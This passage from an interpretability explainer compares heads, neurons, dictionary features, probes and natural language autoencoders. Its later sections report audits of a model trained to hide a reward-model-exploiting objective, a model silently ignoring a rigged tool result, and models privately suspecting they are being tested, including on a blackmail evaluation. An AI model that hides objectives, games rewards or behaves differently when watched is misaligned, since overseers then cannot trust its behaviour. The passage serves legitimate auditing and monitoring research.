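The two attribution methods often disagreed about which nodes belong in a circuit. Their scores for heads and blocks on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 with heads and blocks and 0.16 with neurons. EAP-IG's head-and-block circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. If each circuit had 70 nodes, an overlap of 0.23 would mean about 26 shared nodes, and 0.56 would mean about 50.

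Ablation doesn't settle which method is right about neurons. Removing the neuron circuit found by either method reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, by a margin of about half the original accuracy, even though the two circuits had few neurons in common. Evidently, different sets of neurons can each be necessary for a task, so showing that one circuit is necessary doesn't show that it is the only one. A claim about which neurons perform a task should therefore be checked with a second method.

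### The levels side by side

Gemma 2 2B is the only model on which Li and Subramani tested all three kinds of unit. The table combines their figures for it with more general differences between the levels:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984, in 26 dictionaries |
| Cost of obtaining them | None | None | Training a dictionary for each layer |
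| Add up exactly to the model | Yes | Yes, within MLP blocks | Only with error terms |
| Readability | Some heads are clear, but blocks do too much | Mostly good at strong activations | Often good, but with hidden exceptions |
| Coverage of attention | Shows where heads attend | None | Shows what moved, but not why |
| Reuse across prompts | 91 to 100%, depending on task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as share of accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
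| Use for intervention | Removes many functions at once | Can target one task | Can target or swap concepts |

Li and Subramani didn't test features on the other four models, mainly because they would have had to train more than 100 new dictionaries. Neurons can be listed without any training, but there are far too many for people to describe by hand, so someone still has to pay for a language model to do it. People can describe a few hundred attention heads themselves.

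Exact sums matter because they account for the whole computation. On the prompts in this experiment, the SAEs left 6 percent of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53 percent at layer 22. Li and Subramani kept these errors fixed while removing features, so any information in the errors remained intact.

Heads and blocks have low specificity, so methods that edit a fact by modifying particular weight matrices may also change other behaviours that depend on those matrices. This is less of a concern for interventions on directions in activation space, including those for dictionary features. But a good description of a feature isn't enough to predict what intervening on it will do. Anthropic found that a feature's downstream connections help predict whether it will steer the model.

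### Dictionaries against simpler tools

A researcher who is interested in only one property may not need a dictionary. The simplest alternative is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that don't:

v = average of x with the property − average of x without it

The dot product of v with a new activation then acts as a detector, and adding a multiple of v to the residual stream steers the model. A linear probe is similar, but training chooses the direction that best separates the two groups. Both methods need labelled examples, and neither requires the researcher to identify any other features.

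Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that dictionaries generally failed to outperform simpler methods on useful tasks such as lie detection. This secondary account gives no detailed results, but it agrees with the earlier finding that probes on transcoder features rarely beat probes on neurons.

Simple methods have trouble separating two properties that always occur together in the examples, as gender and profession did in the experiment with professors and nurses. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's would have produced a direction that mixed the two, whereas Marks and colleagues could inspect the dictionary's features individually.

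Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks before announcing a broader change of course in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work aimed directly at problems that matter for developing artificial general intelligence safely. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, test problems that stand in for the real ones. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discusses cases that influenced the change, including one where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

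In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate real misconduct, such as models attacking other people's computer systems.

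Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. These announcements describe decisions about priorities and give no experimental evidence about which units to choose. The priority is a partial explanation that helps to fix a problem, rather than a complete one that may take many years, and a partial explanation may not need a list of features.

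### Describing an activation in words

People still have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

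An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error:

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries of the text that led to each activation, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately. The first stage typically explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs explain 60 to 80 percent.

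The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the reconstructor's accuracy only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Editing a description can also produce a steering vector. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the words related to "rabbit" with ones related to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of its completions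 were odd.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the descriptions capture more than the next words. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Editing the description to say that the formula penalised even numbers made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

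### What the text costs

A description can express a combination of ideas that has no single element in any dictionary. But an NLA has no units whose strengths a researcher can record, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular phrase. The description also covers only the result of a computation, not the algorithm that produced it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a variant that would describe how a stack of layers transforms its input, but it is still in development.

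NLA descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. These checks cover only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's inferences or plans are much harder to verify.

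The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its output may include inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying difference from SAEs and linear probes, which perform much simpler operations.

NLAs also require a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full.

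### Locating a known algorithm

A researcher who already has a hypothesis about an algorithm, such as how GPT-2 chooses the name that occurs only once, should usually start with heads and neurons. Heads suit the steps that move information between tokens, because the researcher can check their attention patterns against the proposed route, while neurons suit calculations at a single token. Neither requires training a dictionary, so a search can't fail because the dictionary lacks a feature. Researchers had already used neurons to explain how GPT-2 chooses a later year, and Goodfire found that transcoder features gave a less tidy account of the same calculation.

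Whole MLP blocks are too coarse for this purpose. The results from Li and Subramani suggest also checking that the proposed circuit matters more for its own task than the circuit for an unrelated task does. If the algorithm has an intermediate result, such as the number 14 when the model adds six months to August, the researcher also needs to find the direction or subspace that represents it, because a list of the heads and neurons involved wouldn't reveal that value.

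### Auditing for an unexpected concept

Text descriptions can suggest ideas that researchers wouldn't have thought to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias favoured recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of the biases and hide that it did.

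AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, they could identify the underlying cause without searching its training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. The researchers had trained both tools on general text that didn't include the invented study.

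Some of the information in the comparison may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activations, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model and already contained knowledge of the study. That knowledge may help an auditor, but it makes the description weaker evidence about any particular activation. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Simpler methods can also be enough. When the agents could search only the pretraining documents, they found the study easily and the NLA gave no benefit.

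Once a description has suggested a hypothesis, features are more useful for testing it. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they influenced its final answer more than the tool's result did.

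### Monitoring for a known concept

A linear probe is usually the best first choice for monitoring one known property. It needs only a dot product at each token, so it can cover an entire conversation with little compute. A single dictionary feature takes just as little compute to run once the dictionary exists, but absorption can make it miss cases that fit its description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. To save compute, they described only 50 random tokens from each response. They found such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never expressed suspicion in writing. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they detected less suspicion than it had openly expressed. The sample often missed the relevant passage, and even the descriptions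 of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test. A probe could check every token, though it would need suitable examples to learn from.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. They may be most useful for problems that nobody has anticipated well enough to train a probe for.

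Before using a probe to explain behaviour, researchers should test whether changing the activation along the probe's direction affects the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a direction for suspicion of being tested by comparing a prompt that told Opus 4.6 it was being tested with a matched control prompt. On the three alignment evaluations where the model had initially shown suspicion, subtracting this direction reduced both the suspicion it expressed in writing and the signs of suspicion in NLA descriptions.
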